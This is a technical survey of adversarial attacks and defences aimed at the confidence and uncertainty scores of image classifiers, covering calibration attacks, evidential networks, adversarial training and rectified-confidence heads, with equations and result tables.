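ACE's main limitation is that line 2 requires the true labels. An attacker without them could assume that the classifier is always right, which is true for 93.54% of CIFAR-10 images with the VGG16 SelectiveNet, but the attack would then lower the scores of misclassified images too.

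Galil and El-Yaniv also describe an attacker who does not care whether the model's predictions are correct. Someone who wants to bankrupt a lender could raise the model's confidence in every loan approval and lower its confidence in every refusal, using only the predicted decision as a label.

### Raising confidence on every input

Ledda and colleagues' attack needs no true labels because it lowers the uncertainty of every prediction, right or wrong. If every confidence score then passes a fixed threshold, all inputs are accepted and the selective risk rises to the classifier's overall error rate. Raising all the scores does not necessarily reverse their order, so the attack is a bigger threat to a fixed threshold than to a rule that picks the most confident answers.

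They ran PGD for 150 steps on CIFAR-10 classifiers that used dropout or ensembles of five networks, with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. The most obvious objective is the variance among the predictions, which they minimised in their minimum variance attack. Their stabilising attack instead minimises

−log p̄_c(x + δ)

where p̄ is the average prediction over several passes and c is the class that is already most likely. Pulling every prediction towards the same class reduces their disagreement and also makes the average more certain. The stabilising attack lowered both entropy and variance more than the minimum variance attack did, even though variance is not in its loss. As with SelectiveNet, attacking the class probabilities worked better than attacking the uncertainty measure itself. Neither attack reduced accuracy.

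A further variant pushed the average towards the most likely wrong class, as Carlini and Wagner had done. Uncertainty rose as the image approached the class boundary and fell only after the label had changed. An attacker who saves the first image with a wrong label therefore stops while uncertainty is still high.

Ledda and colleagues found ensembles the least robust of the methods they tested, whereas the ACE results had suggested the opposite. At 8/255 the variance fell to around 10⁻⁶ for ensembles and around 10⁻⁴ for networks trained with dropout. But the ACE study took one small step and measured how much the ranking worsened, while Ledda and colleagues took 150 steps and measured how low the uncertainty could go. Dropout's randomness may also have made it harder to attack, because the attacker can compute gradients through all five members of an ensemble but has to reduce the variance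 for dropout patterns that have not yet been drawn.

The attack also worked on images from outside the training classes, which an uncertainty estimate should flag. Ledda and colleagues added 900 such images from CIFAR-100 to 600 CIFAR-10 images and perturbed the CIFAR-100 images. As the perturbation budget grew, the selection rule began to reject CIFAR-10 images before CIFAR-100 images.

They also tested deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), which needs only one pass. DUQ learns a centre for each class in feature space, predicts the class with the nearest centre and uses the distance to that centre as its uncertainty. Moving an image towards a wrong centre can therefore both change the label and lower the uncertainty. Small changes to unfamiliar images quickly degraded the uncertainty ranking. Larger changes did not reduce accuracy on the accepted images to zero, perhaps because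 unfamiliar images start too far from any centre.

A semantic segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, so its uncertainty estimate is a map over the picture. Ledda and colleagues attacked such a network on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs of everyday objects, with a budget of 2/255. The minimum variance attack lowered uncertainty overall but left much of it along the edges of objects, where the predicted class has to change abruptly. They then pushed every pixel towards the most common class in the picture, usually the background. This removed the edges and lowered uncertainty at each pixel, but it also erased objects from the predicted map, so this attack does not keep the labels unchanged. The evidence is two example pictures, with no averages over the data set.

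Ledda and colleagues defined the underconfidence attack but did not implement it. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) supplied a loss that pulls the prediction towards equal probabilities for all classes.

### Calibration attacks

A classifier is calibrated if, among answers given with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

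ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracy in bin m − mean confidence in bin m|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N the total. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, designed four attacks that raise this error without changing any label:

- The underconfidence attack minimises the gap between the predicted class's probability and the runner-up's.
- The overconfidence attack minimises one minus the predicted class's probability.
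- The maximum miscalibration attack applies the underconfidence attack to right answers and the overconfidence attack to wrong ones. Like ACE, it needs the true labels.
- The random confidence attack draws a target confidence for each image and moves the score towards it. The resulting scores look less extreme but carry little information.

The maximum expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the accuracy q and the number of classes K. In the worst case, every wrong answer has a confidence of 1 and every right answer has a confidence of 1/K, the lowest a top class can have. The ECE is then q · (1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) = 1 − q/K.

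Obadinma and colleagues ran a black-box and a white-box version of each attack. The black-box version tries up to 1,000 random changes and keeps those that help, while the white-box version takes ten PGD steps. Both had a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. The table gives the ECE on CIFAR-100 for ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 88.1% accuracy, and ViT, a vision transformer with 93.5% accuracy.

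| Attack | ResNet-50, black-box | ResNet-50, white-box | ViT, black-box | ViT, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Underconfidence | 0.540 | 0.213 | 0.572 | 0.277 |
| Overconfidence | 0.124 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.045 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 0.187 | 0.616 | 0.260 |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 0.187 | 0.549 | 0.236 |

The white-box results are weaker because many useful PGD steps would have changed the label. To prevent this, Obadinma and colleagues randomly discarded most of each update in the underconfidence attack. A white-box attacker can also run the black-box attack, so the lower numbers reflect this version of PGD and don't show that revealing the weights is safe. On Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, however, the white-box underconfidence attack on ResNet-50 was slightly stronger than the black-box one (0.388 versus 0.361).

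For ResNet-50 the ceiling on the ECE is 0.991, well above the 0.606 achieved. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the difference to the limited number of iterations. The underconfidence loss is probably another reason, because it reaches zero as soon as two classes tie, which can happen at a confidence near 0.5, far above 1/100.

The overconfidence attack raised ViT's average confidence from 88% to 97%. This lowered its ECE, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, because the network had been underconfident. But a selection rule with a fixed confidence threshold could still accept more mistakes after the attack.

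Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it. For ResNet-50 images at about 90% confidence, a ten-point drop took 8.5 queries on average and a ten-point rise took 36.5. Part of this difference comes from the softmax scale, since going from 90% to 80% lowers the odds from 9 to 4, while going from 90% to 99% raises them from 9 to 99. The difference was smaller for images starting at 80%, where a drop took 6.5 queries and a rise took 9.8.

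The perturbations were also harder to detect than those of ordinary attacks. One detector compares an image's features with the distribution of each class in the training data. On CIFAR-100 its AUROC was 0.998 for the ordinary black-box attack, 0.902 for the underconfidence version and 0.781 for the overconfidence version.

Obadinma and colleagues tested existing defences and two of their own against the black-box maximum miscalibration attack. These are results for CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, except in the last row, which gives the best calibrated under attack of three wider networks from a public robustness ranking:

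| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before attack | ECE after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Spline recalibration | 87.6% | 0.020 | 0.681 |
| Adversarial training | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| AAA | 88.0% | 0.038 | 0.225 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 |
| Robust network from the ranking | 62.2% | 0.190 | 0.209 |

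Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one constant, chosen on clean images, and spline recalibration fits a more flexible curve. Both improved calibration before the attack but not after it. Adversarial training helped somewhat but lowered accuracy, and *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) warns that gains in robust accuracy can come with a worse uncertainty ranking.

AAA is designed to mislead query-based attackers by slightly altering the scores that a network returns. A white-box attacker could use the unaltered logits, so AAA's good result is little evidence that it is robust to white-box attacks.

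Compression scaling, Obadinma and colleagues' own method, squeezes all confidence values into the top few of 15 bins, on the assumption that an accurate classifier should usually be confident. After an attack lowers the scores of many right answers, this brings average confidence back towards the accuracy and reduces the ECE. But the mapping keeps the scores in order. If the attack leaves a right answer at 0.50 and a wrong one at 0.95, compression might move them to 0.90 and 0.99, and a rule that picks the more confident answer would still pick the wrong one.

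## Evidential networks and adversarial training

Most of the attacks described so far changed scores computed from class probabilities, which do not show how much training data supports them. A classifier may give two classes 0.5 each because the picture is ambiguous or because the training data contained nothing similar. Researchers call uncertainty from ambiguous data aleatoric and uncertainty from a lack of knowledge epistemic. Dropout and ensembles need several predictions to estimate epistemic uncertainty, while an evidential network estimates it in a single pass by outputting an amount of evidence along with the class probabilities.

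### Evidence behind a probability

For K classes, the network outputs K positive numbers α₁, …, α_K. These are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Its mean gives the prediction:

α₀ = α₁ + … + α_K

p̄ⱼ = αⱼ / α₀

Each αⱼ acts like a count of examples of class j, and their sum α₀, the precision, measures the total evidence. Many designs set αⱼ = eⱼ + 1, where the evidence eⱼ is zero or more. With no evidence, every αⱼ equals 1 and the distribution is flat, so all sets of class probabilities are equally plausible.

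A common uncertainty score is the differential entropy, which is high when the distribution is spread out:

h(α) = Σⱼ ln Γ(αⱼ) − ln Γ(α₀) − Σⱼ (αⱼ − 1)(ψ(αⱼ) − ψ(α₀))

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, and ψ is the derivative of its logarithm. Another score, the mutual information, is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the average entropy of the class probabilities drawn from the distribution. The table compares two three-class outputs with the same class probabilities but different amounts of evidence.

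| Quantity | Low evidence | High evidence |
|---|---|---|
| α | 8, 1, 1 | 80, 10, 10 |
| Class probabilities | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Precision α₀ | 10 | 100 |
| Standard deviation of the first probability | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Entropy of the class probabilities | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Mutual information | 0.084 | 0.010 |
| Differential entropy | −2.62 | −4.24 |

Multiplying every Dirichlet parameter α by ten leaves the class probabilities unchanged, so a rule based on the top probability or the entropy of those probabilities gives the same confidence as before. Confidence rises sharply if the rule instead uses the precision, the mutual information or the differential entropy. An attacker who scales α this way can therefore make an input look familiar without changing its label or its class probabilities. All these scores are smooth functions of the network's output, so the attacker can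 get their gradients from one pass, without averaging over random networks.

### Attacks on four Dirichlet networks

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, attacked four designs that differ in where the evidence comes from:

- PriorNet sees a second, unrelated data set during training and learns to output a flat distribution for it.
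- EvNet minimises the expected squared error between the true label and the class probabilities drawn from its Dirichlet distribution.
- DDNet fits its distribution to the predictions of five separately trained networks.
- PostNet estimates how densely the training data lie around an input's features and assigns more evidence where they are dense.

Kopetzki and colleagues ran two kinds of attack with PGD. Their label attack maximises only the classification loss. Their uncertainty attack targets only differential entropy, raising it for familiar inputs or lowering it for unfamiliar ones. They limited the Euclidean distance between the original and the altered input. A limit of 0.5 is fairly tight for CIFAR-10, where the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel value allows a distance of up to about 1.7.

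They first ran the label attack and tested whether low differential entropy still identified correct answers, using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR). Precision is the share of selected answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that are selected. A random ranking has an AUC-PR about equal to the accuracy, which the attack lowers, so the table gives both AUC-PR and accuracy as percentages for CIFAR-10.

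| Network | Accuracy, no attack | AUC-PR, no attack | Accuracy, limit 0.2 | AUC-PR, limit 0.2 | Accuracy, limit 0.5 | AUC-PR, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 89.5 | 98.7 | 51.7 | 56.2 | 13.2 | 7.8 |
| PriorNet | 88.2 | 92.9 | 68.4 | 60.5 | 54.0 | 37.6 |
| DDNet | 86.1 | 97.6 | 59.1 | 78.3 | 20.5 | 18.1 |
| EvNet | 89.8 | 97.9 | 48.8 | 57.2 | 11.5 | 10.2 |

Much of the fall in AUC-PR comes from the lower accuracy. At a limit of 0.2, three of the networks still ranked their answers better than chance. At 0.5, all four ranked them worse than chance, although the attack did not target the uncertainty.

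The differential entropy was also a poor detector of attacked images. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, a random score has an AUC-PR of 50%, and the worst possible score has 1 − ln 2, or about 31%. PostNet scored 67% at a limit of 0.2 but 31% at 4.0, where it was nearly always more certain about attacked images than clean ones. It scored 74% against the single-step FGSM at the same limit, so testing with only this weak attack would have made detection appear to work. Detection was better on MNIST, where PriorNet scored 97% against PGD at a limit of 0.5.

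The uncertainty attack targeted the other use of evidence, telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The table gives the AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 images from SVHN house numbers under an attack limit of 0.5. The attacker altered only one group at a time.

| Network | No attack | CIFAR-10 images attacked | SVHN images attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 0.870 | 0.302 | 0.335 |
| PriorNet | 0.624 | 0.138 | 0.148 |
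| DDNet | 0.870 | 0.293 | 0.262 |
| EvNet | 0.880 | 0.246 | 0.479 |

Every value under attack was below 0.5, so SVHN house numbers tended to look more familiar to the networks than the CIFAR-10 images they had trained on. Attacks on the precision and the mutual information gave similar results. PostNet's mutual information was more robust to attacks on CIFAR-10 images, falling from 0.829 to 0.513, but attacks on SVHN images reduced it to 0.089.

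On measurements of motor currents, an attack on unfamiliar inputs lowered PostNet's AUROC from 0.853 to 0.273 at a perturbation limit of 0.5, but at a limit of 4.0 the AUROC was 0.995. Kopetzki and colleagues suggest that PostNet's density estimate works better on tabular data. However, every change allowed at 0.5 is also allowed at 4.0, so a perfect attack would do at least as much damage at the larger limit. The high AUROC at 4.0 therefore shows that PGD searched badly there, and it is probably not a sign of robustness.

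### Certified, but on one side

Kopetzki and colleagues also used randomised smoothing to compute certificates, which do not depend on any particular attack. The method adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to an input many times and takes the majority decision. If the decision wins with a probability of at least p, no change smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can overturn the majority, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.98, R is about 1.03. The guarantee covers the majority decision and not the network's answer from a single pass, so an evidential network that relies on it loses its speed advantage.

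To get a yes-or-no decision, Kopetzki and colleagues set a threshold on the differential entropy, chosen for each network on held-out data. They then measured the percentage of inputs that the smoothed rule classified correctly as familiar (CIFAR-10) or unfamiliar (SVHN) with a certificate. These are the results for σ = 0.5:

| Network | Standard training, CIFAR-10 / SVHN | Training with random noise, CIFAR-10 / SVHN | Training on uncertainty attacks, CIFAR-10 / SVHN |
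|---|---|---|---|
| PriorNet | 100 / 0 | 89.3 / 38.7 | 100 / 0 |
| PostNet | 0 / 100 | 65.3 / 73.2 | 0 / 100 |
| DDNet | 53.0 / 77.6 | 80.5 / 45.1 | 0 / 100 |
| EvNet | 13.1 / 94.3 | 63.9 / 85.6 | 1.0 / 99.8 |

PriorNet's 100% comes from a rule that calls every input familiar, and PostNet's from one that calls every input unfamiliar. Such rules are perfectly stable but useless. The certificates for the misclassified group are worse than no certificate, because they guarantee that small changes will not correct the error. Training on uncertainty attacks pushed DDNet and EvNet to the same stable but useless behaviour. Training with random noise gave the best balance, particularly for EvNet, whose mean certified distance was 0.98 for familiar images and 0.81 for unfamiliar ones.

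Training on label attacks had little effect on the uncertainty estimates. When CIFAR-10 images were attacked at a perturbation limit of 0.5, the AUC-PR for separating them from SVHN changed by about five points at most. Accuracy at that limit also changed little, rising from 11.5% to 14.6% for EvNet and falling slightly for PostNet. Adversarially trained networks in later work do far better at about the same limit, so this experiment is weak evidence against adversarial training in general.

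### How far can the entropy move?

Adversarial training, in its usual form, solves

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where θ are the network's weights. At each step, an attack finds a damaging change δ within the budget, and the network then learns to classify the changed input correctly. The aim is to protect the label. Ledda and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, argue that it also protects the uncertainty.

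They measure each input's uncertainty span, which is the highest entropy an attacker can reach within the budget minus the lowest. ACE, the calibration attacks and attempts to disguise unfamiliar inputs all move scores within this span, so a narrow span should limit all of them.

Their theoretical argument covers two classes. Suppose inputs like x belong to class A with probability z, and the classifier gives A the probability α (a single number here, not a Dirichlet parameter). Standard training is optimal at α = z. Now let an attacker lower the probability of the true class by β, whichever class that is. The expected loss becomes

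−z · ln(α − β) − (1 − z) · ln(1 − α − β)

and setting its derivative to zero gives

α = z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the best output is 0.74, and its entropy is 0.57 instead of 0.33. Adversarial training therefore makes a classifier less confident than the data justify. Ledda and colleagues conclude that an overconfidence attack must reduce the entropy by more, because it starts higher. An underconfidence attack is also harder, because two-class entropy peaks at the decision boundary and a robust network keeps more inputs away from it.

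Neither step bounds the span. In the example, an attacker who can also raise a probability by 0.2 could move 0.74 to 0.94, above the standard classifier's 0.9. The span narrows only if training makes β smaller, and the derivation takes β as given. With more than two classes, the boundary is also no longer the point of highest entropy. A tie between two of ten classes has an entropy of 0.69 if the other eight have zero probability, while equal probabilities for all ten give 2.30. Ledda and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is limited to two classes and an ideal equilibrium.

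The experiments used 23 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public ranking, and 150 steps of PGD on 8,000 images per data set. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the mean span ranged from 0.335 to 0.920, excluding one network with a span of 0.149 whose design is known to obstruct gradient attacks. For ImageNet at 4/255, it ranged from 1.35 to 2.27, where the maximum entropy for 1,000 classes is 6.91. On average, an attacker could still move the entropy by 15% to 40% of its maximum on CIFAR-10 and by 20% to 33% on ImageNet.

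Robust accuracy did not reliably predict the span. On CIFAR-10, a network with 63.9% robust accuracy had the widest span, and a small ResNet-18 with 52.5% had the narrowest of the reliable ones. The ResNet-18's score moved little, but the network was so underconfident that, even without an attack, its confidence averaged 39 percentage points below its accuracy. An operator with a fixed confidence threshold would have had to reject many correct answers.

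Several ImageNet networks became overconfident. One was almost perfectly calibrated before the attack, but afterwards its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 28 points.

Ledda and colleagues also disguised unfamiliar images. They mixed 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 800 from new CIFAR-100 classes and attacked only the 800. At 8/255, AUROC fell from 0.836 to 0.674 for one of the better networks and from 0.840 to 0.348 for the network with the widest span. They describe most of these declines as partial, in contrast to the complete failure of undefended networks in their 2023 study. But the 2024 tables include no undefended network, so they do not show how much of the range adversarial training removed.

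### A narrower range and a reversed ranking

Galil and El-Yaniv reported in 2021 that a standard adversarially trained network had little protection against ACE. The two findings do not conflict, because ACE attacks the order of the scores, and a small change is enough to reverse the order of two close scores.

In four of the best-performing CIFAR-10 networks in the 2024 study, most entropies lay between 0.6 and 1.8 without an attack, and the networks' mean spans were about 0.35 to 0.38. Suppose a right answer has an entropy of 1.0 and a wrong one 1.2, and each can move by 0.18 in either direction. An attacker can raise the right answer to 1.18 and lower the wrong one to 1.02, which reverses their order. With moves of this size, an attacker can reverse any pair less than 0.36 apart. Adversarial training makes this easier if it reduces the gaps between scores as much as it reduces the distance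 an attacker can move them.

The span is therefore more informative about fixed thresholds than about rankings. Comparing the two findings directly would require running ACE on the 23 networks and on undefended networks with the same architectures, then measuring the AURC. Obadinma and colleagues' calibration attacks on an adversarially trained network also suggest that adversarial training gives partial protection.

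### Training the evidence to stay put

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (July 2026) evaluates adversarially trained networks as selective classifiers. It compares six existing training methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaging results over clean and attacked images. Its main attack is AutoAttack, a standard collection of white-box and black-box attacks on the label. IKL-AT, a recent method, had higher average accuracy than plain adversarial training (69.9% versus 68.1%) but a worse AUGRC (8.00 versus 7.85 after multiplying by 100, where lower is better).

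The paper's own method, evidential adversarial training or EV-AT, trains a Dirichlet network with αⱼ = eⱼ + 1. For each training image x, the method proceeds as follows:

1. Compute η = log α for the clean image.
2. Run PGD to find an altered image whose η differs from it as much as possible.
3. Update the weights to lower an evidential classification loss on the clean image plus β times the difference between the two η vectors.

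In this objective, β is a weight, not the attack strength from the earlier derivation. The logarithm matters because it controls relative changes. If no component of η moves by more than ρ, each αⱼ and the total evidence change by a factor of at most e^ρ, and each class probability changes by a factor of at most e^(2ρ). For ρ = 0.1, these factors are 1.11 and 1.22. A small enough change in the probabilities also does not change the accept-or-reject decision, except near the threshold. This guarantee requires a known ρ, which the training procedure does not certify. In one comparison, the full method had an average accuracy of 71.5% and an AUGRC of 6.67, while matching α instead of its logarithm gave 67.3% and 10.26.

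EV-AT reached an average accuracy of 71.8% and an AUGRC of 6.52 across four kinds of data augmentation. The strongest earlier method overall, TRADES-AWP, had 70.3% and 7.68.

EV-AT trains against an attack on the evidence, but the attacks in its test protocol (PGD with 20 steps, PGD with 100 steps and AutoAttack) target the label. With basic augmentation, its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.857 on clean images and 0.970 under AutoAttack. The AUROC probably rose because AutoAttack only needs to push an image across a class boundary, where uncertainty is high. An attack on the ranking would have lowered it. Plain adversarial training had slightly higher AUROCs of 0.868 and 0.975, so EV-AT's lower AUGRC with this augmentation came from its higher accuracy and not from a better ranking.

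The measured risk from accepted errors also depended on the test attack. For TRADES-AWP with one augmentation, the AUGRC on attacked images was 11.17 under AutoAttack and 13.41 under PGD with 100 steps, even though AutoAttack generally fools more images. This may be because PGD often produces wrong answers with very high confidence. An attacker who deliberately lowers the entropy of wrong answers might raise the AUGRC further.

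It is also unclear whether attacking the evidence during training helped. When the researchers replaced that inner attack with an ordinary label attack, average accuracy fell slightly, from 71.5% to 71.3%, but the AUGRC improved from 6.67 to 6.38. An attack on the uncertainty at test time might favour the evidence-based version, but the test protocol does not include one.

The paper's stated rejection rule uses the entropy of the class probabilities, which does not depend on the total amount of evidence. The outputs (8, 1, 1) and (80, 10, 10) therefore get the same score. When every method used this rule, EV-AT still outperformed TRADES-AWP, with an AUGRC of 7.99 against 8.49, averaged over clean images and PGD with 100 steps. This suggests that the training improved the probabilities themselves, but the comparison does not test whether the amount of evidence is hard to manipulate.

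### AEGIS: evidence as a detector

*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) uses an evidential network to help detect manipulated images. A first network classifies the image as clean or as one of five kinds of attack. The system then makes ten altered copies, using flips, blur, compression and similar changes, and passes them through an image classifier. It computes five measures of instability, such as how often the predicted label changes. A small evidential network turns these measures into a final category and an uncertainty u = K/S, where K is the number of categories (6) and S is the sum of the α values. The uncertainty falls from 1 with no evidence (S = 6) to 0.1 with 54 units of evidence (S = 60).

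On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the AUROC was 0.961 for FGSM and 0.942 for PGD. It was 0.910 for patches, 0.894 for changes to properties such as texture, and 0.883 for geometric changes such as rotation. The average entropy of the final network's output was 0.23 for clean images and 1.45 for PGD examples. Replacing the evidential network with a softmax classifier lowered the overall AUROC from 0.921 to 0.858. Boughdiri and colleagues say they trained the evidential network only on clean images, so it is unclear how it learned to distinguish five kinds of attack.

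The threat model is white-box, but the reported attacks aim to make the image classifier wrong. None is designed to lower u or raise the evidence for the "clean" category. The tests on unseen attacks combine PGD with rotation and scaling, which makes the images unfamiliar but does not target the detector. The AUROC on these tests was 0.865.

An attacker aiming at the whole system would look for an image that gets the same wrong label in all ten copies. Expectation over transformation could handle the random flips and blurs, and BPDA could handle steps such as compression or counting label changes. Boughdiri and colleagues note that earlier confidence-based detectors are weak against adaptive attacks, which can cause errors while keeping confidence high. They also list adaptive attacks among the remaining risks of their own detector.

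## Rectified confidence: a defence with an added head

An auxiliary head can also correct the confidence of an ordinary classifier. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, adversarially trained a classifier together with a small head that learns how far to lower the classifier's confidence. They proved that the corrected score separates right answers from wrong ones wherever the head is accurate enough. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, attacked this defence and several others, and found that this one worked about as well as using the classifier's own confidence.

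### What adversarial training already provides

The head is only useful if it beats the top softmax probability of the same network, and adversarial training improves that probability as a score. Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, explained why. Suppose the attacker can find a wrong answer with confidence p near some image. The true class then has a probability of at most 1 − p, so the loss there is at least −ln(1 − p). If the average worst-case loss is L, Markov's inequality gives

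share of images with such an error ≤ L / (−ln(1 − p))

With L = 0.5, the bound is 72% for errors with a confidence of at least 0.5, 22% for 0.9 and 11% for 0.99. It therefore allows many low-confidence errors but few very confident ones. In experiments, Wu and colleagues found that their network's confidence distinguished right from wrong answers well under small perturbations, but not reliably as the perturbation budget approached 0.03, just below the usual 8/255.

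### Correcting the top probability

Pang and colleagues reject images that the classifier is likely to mislabel, whether or not the images have been attacked. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier still labels more than half of attacked images correctly, so rejecting every attacked image would discard many correct answers.

The defence's ideal score, true confidence, is the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. ConfidNet estimates the same quantity. The table shows the accuracy on accepted CIFAR-10 images when the threshold rejects at most 5% of correct predictions. The attack is ten-step PGD.

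| Training | Images | No rejection | Top probability | True confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Clean | 95.36% | 98.40% | 100% |
| Standard | Attacked | 0.22% | 0.18% | 100% |
| Adversarial | Clean | 82.67% | 87.39% | 96.55% |
| Adversarial | Attacked | 53.58% | 57.23% | 88.75% |

With standard training, the 100% accuracy on accepted attacked images covers very few images. The classifier was right on only 0.22% of attacked images, so a rule that accepts only right answers must reject the rest.

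The head's task is to estimate true confidence without the label. Let ŷ be the predicted class, y the true class, and p the probabilities from the softmax. The head outputs a number A(x) between 0 and 1, and the rectified confidence is

R(x) = p_ŷ(x) · A(x)

The ideal head output is A* = p_y / p_ŷ, which makes R equal to the true confidence. Suppose the classifier gives 0.6 to "cat", 0.3 to "dog" and 0.1 to "bird". If the animal is a cat, A* is 1 and R stays at 0.6. If it is a dog, A* is 0.5 and R falls to 0.3.

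With T for the true confidence, the head's training loss is the binary cross-entropy

−T · ln R − (1 − T) · ln(1 − R)

which is smallest when R = T. Training treats T as a constant here, because otherwise the classifier could reduce the loss by changing its own probabilities. The total loss adds this term, with a weight of 1, to the ordinary classification loss. Both terms use images that PGD has altered to fool the classifier. Pang and colleagues note that the training attack could target the head as well, but their formulation leaves this as an option.

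Adversarial training may give the head more mistakes to learn from than ConfidNet has, since the classifier misclassifies a large share of attacked images. The head also has less to learn because it only needs to lower the top probability on errors. When Pang and colleagues used the head's output alone as the score, accuracy among accepted images under ten-step PGD fell from 58.39% to 56.97%.

The head has two layers and uses the same features as the classifier. It adds about 1% to the size of a ResNet-18 and to its training time.

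### When the score separates right from wrong

The theory starts with a lemma about true confidence, T, which is the probability p_y that the classifier assigns to the true class. Suppose the top probability, p_ŷ, exceeds 1/2. If the prediction is right, T = p_ŷ > 1/2. If it is wrong, p_y and p_ŷ are probabilities of different classes, so they sum to at most 1 and T ≤ 1 − p_ŷ < 1/2. A rule that requires both the top probability and the true confidence to exceed 1/2 therefore never accepts an error, however the attacker has changed the input.

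The theorem replaces T with the learned score R. Its condition is that the head's error at the input is bounded by some ξ, with 0 ≤ ξ < 1:

|A(x) − A*(x)| ≤ ξ/2

An alternative condition requires A and A* to be within a factor of 2/(2 − ξ) of each other. If either condition holds and the top probability exceeds 1/(2 − ξ), R is above 1/2 for a right answer and below 1/2 for a wrong one.

The proof for the first condition is short. For a right answer A* = 1, so A is at least (2 − ξ)/2, and multiplying it by a top probability above 1/(2 − ξ) gives more than 1/2. For a wrong answer,

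R ≤ p_y + p_ŷ · ξ/2 ≤ 1 − p_ŷ · (1 − ξ/2) < 1/2

where the second step uses p_y ≤ 1 − p_ŷ. With ξ = 0.5, for example, the head may be off by 0.25 and the top probability must exceed 0.67. With ξ = 0.9, the head may be off by 0.45 but the top probability must exceed 0.91.

The theorem does not limit how large the head's error can become at an attacked input. To get a wrong answer with top probability p accepted at R > 1/2, the attacker needs a point where the head's output is too high by more than

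1 − 1/(2p)

This is 0.44 for p = 0.9 but only 0.17 for p = 0.6. Low-confidence errors are therefore the easier targets, and adversarial training controls them least. The defender cannot check the condition on a given input, because calculating A* requires the true class.

Pang and colleagues acknowledge that only about half of their attacked images met the theorem's conditions. Dividing the logits by a temperature below 1 raises the top probabilities, so more images pass the confidence threshold. It also pushes true confidence towards 0 or 1, which requires a more accurate head. With a temperature of 1/8 in the head's loss, accuracy among accepted images under ten-step PGD rose from 58.39% to 61.12%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 86.91% to 85.18%. A temperature of 1/16 lowered both accuracies, to 55.15% and 80.22%.

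Pang and colleagues also responded to Tramèr (2021), whose *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* suggests that a robust rejection rule should be about as hard to learn as a robust classifier. They compared learning a head with error ξ to solving a classification problem with at most 2/ξ classes. For ξ = 0.1 this means at most 20 classes, which they expected to be harder than CIFAR-10 and easier than CIFAR-100. This rough analogy applies to ordinary test images. They estimated the difficulty under attack from the performance of certified classifiers.

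### Results against attacks on the label

The main experiments use R alone as the confidence score, without the separate confidence threshold in the theorem. Pang and colleagues explain that using two thresholds makes it difficult to control how many correct predictions are rejected. The experiments therefore test the trained head but not the two-threshold rule that the theorem covers.

The next table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy on accepted CIFAR-10 images, again with at most 5% of correct predictions rejected. The attack is PGD with 100 steps and ten restarts, aimed only at the label. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the predictions for clean and attacked images.

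| Training | Score | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | Top probability | 86.52% | 57.30% | 34.77% |
| Standard adversarial | SelectiveNet's selector | 84.19% | 56.41% | 35.25% |
| Standard adversarial | Rectified confidence | 86.91% | 58.21% | 35.32% |
| TRADES | Top probability | 86.07% | 57.62% | 37.55% |
| TRADES | Rectified confidence | 86.47% | 58.52% | 38.06% |

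At 8/255, rectified confidence gains 0.9 percentage points over the top probability with either training method. Some of this gain may come from the extra training loss rather than the new score. In a separate comparison under ten-step PGD, rectified confidence reached 58.39%, and the top probability, apparently from a network trained with the same loss, reached 58.49%.

Under AutoAttack, accuracy was 48.62% without rejection and 84.32% among accepted images. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails to change the label. The confidence score therefore only has to separate correctly classified clean images from misclassified attacked ones.

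### Attacks on the head

*Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models* (2024) reports that Deep Neural Rejection, an older defence, had a robust accuracy of 96.1% on one network against an ordinary attack and 0.00% against an adaptive one.

Pang and colleagues also attacked their own score at a budget of 8/255, using 500 steps, ten restarts and five objectives that combine a wrong label with a high R. They report that rectified confidence still outperformed the alternatives. One baseline, the top probability of an ordinary adversarially trained network, gave 56.73% accuracy among accepted images when the attack targeted only the label and 52.19% when it maximised confidence in each wrong class in turn.

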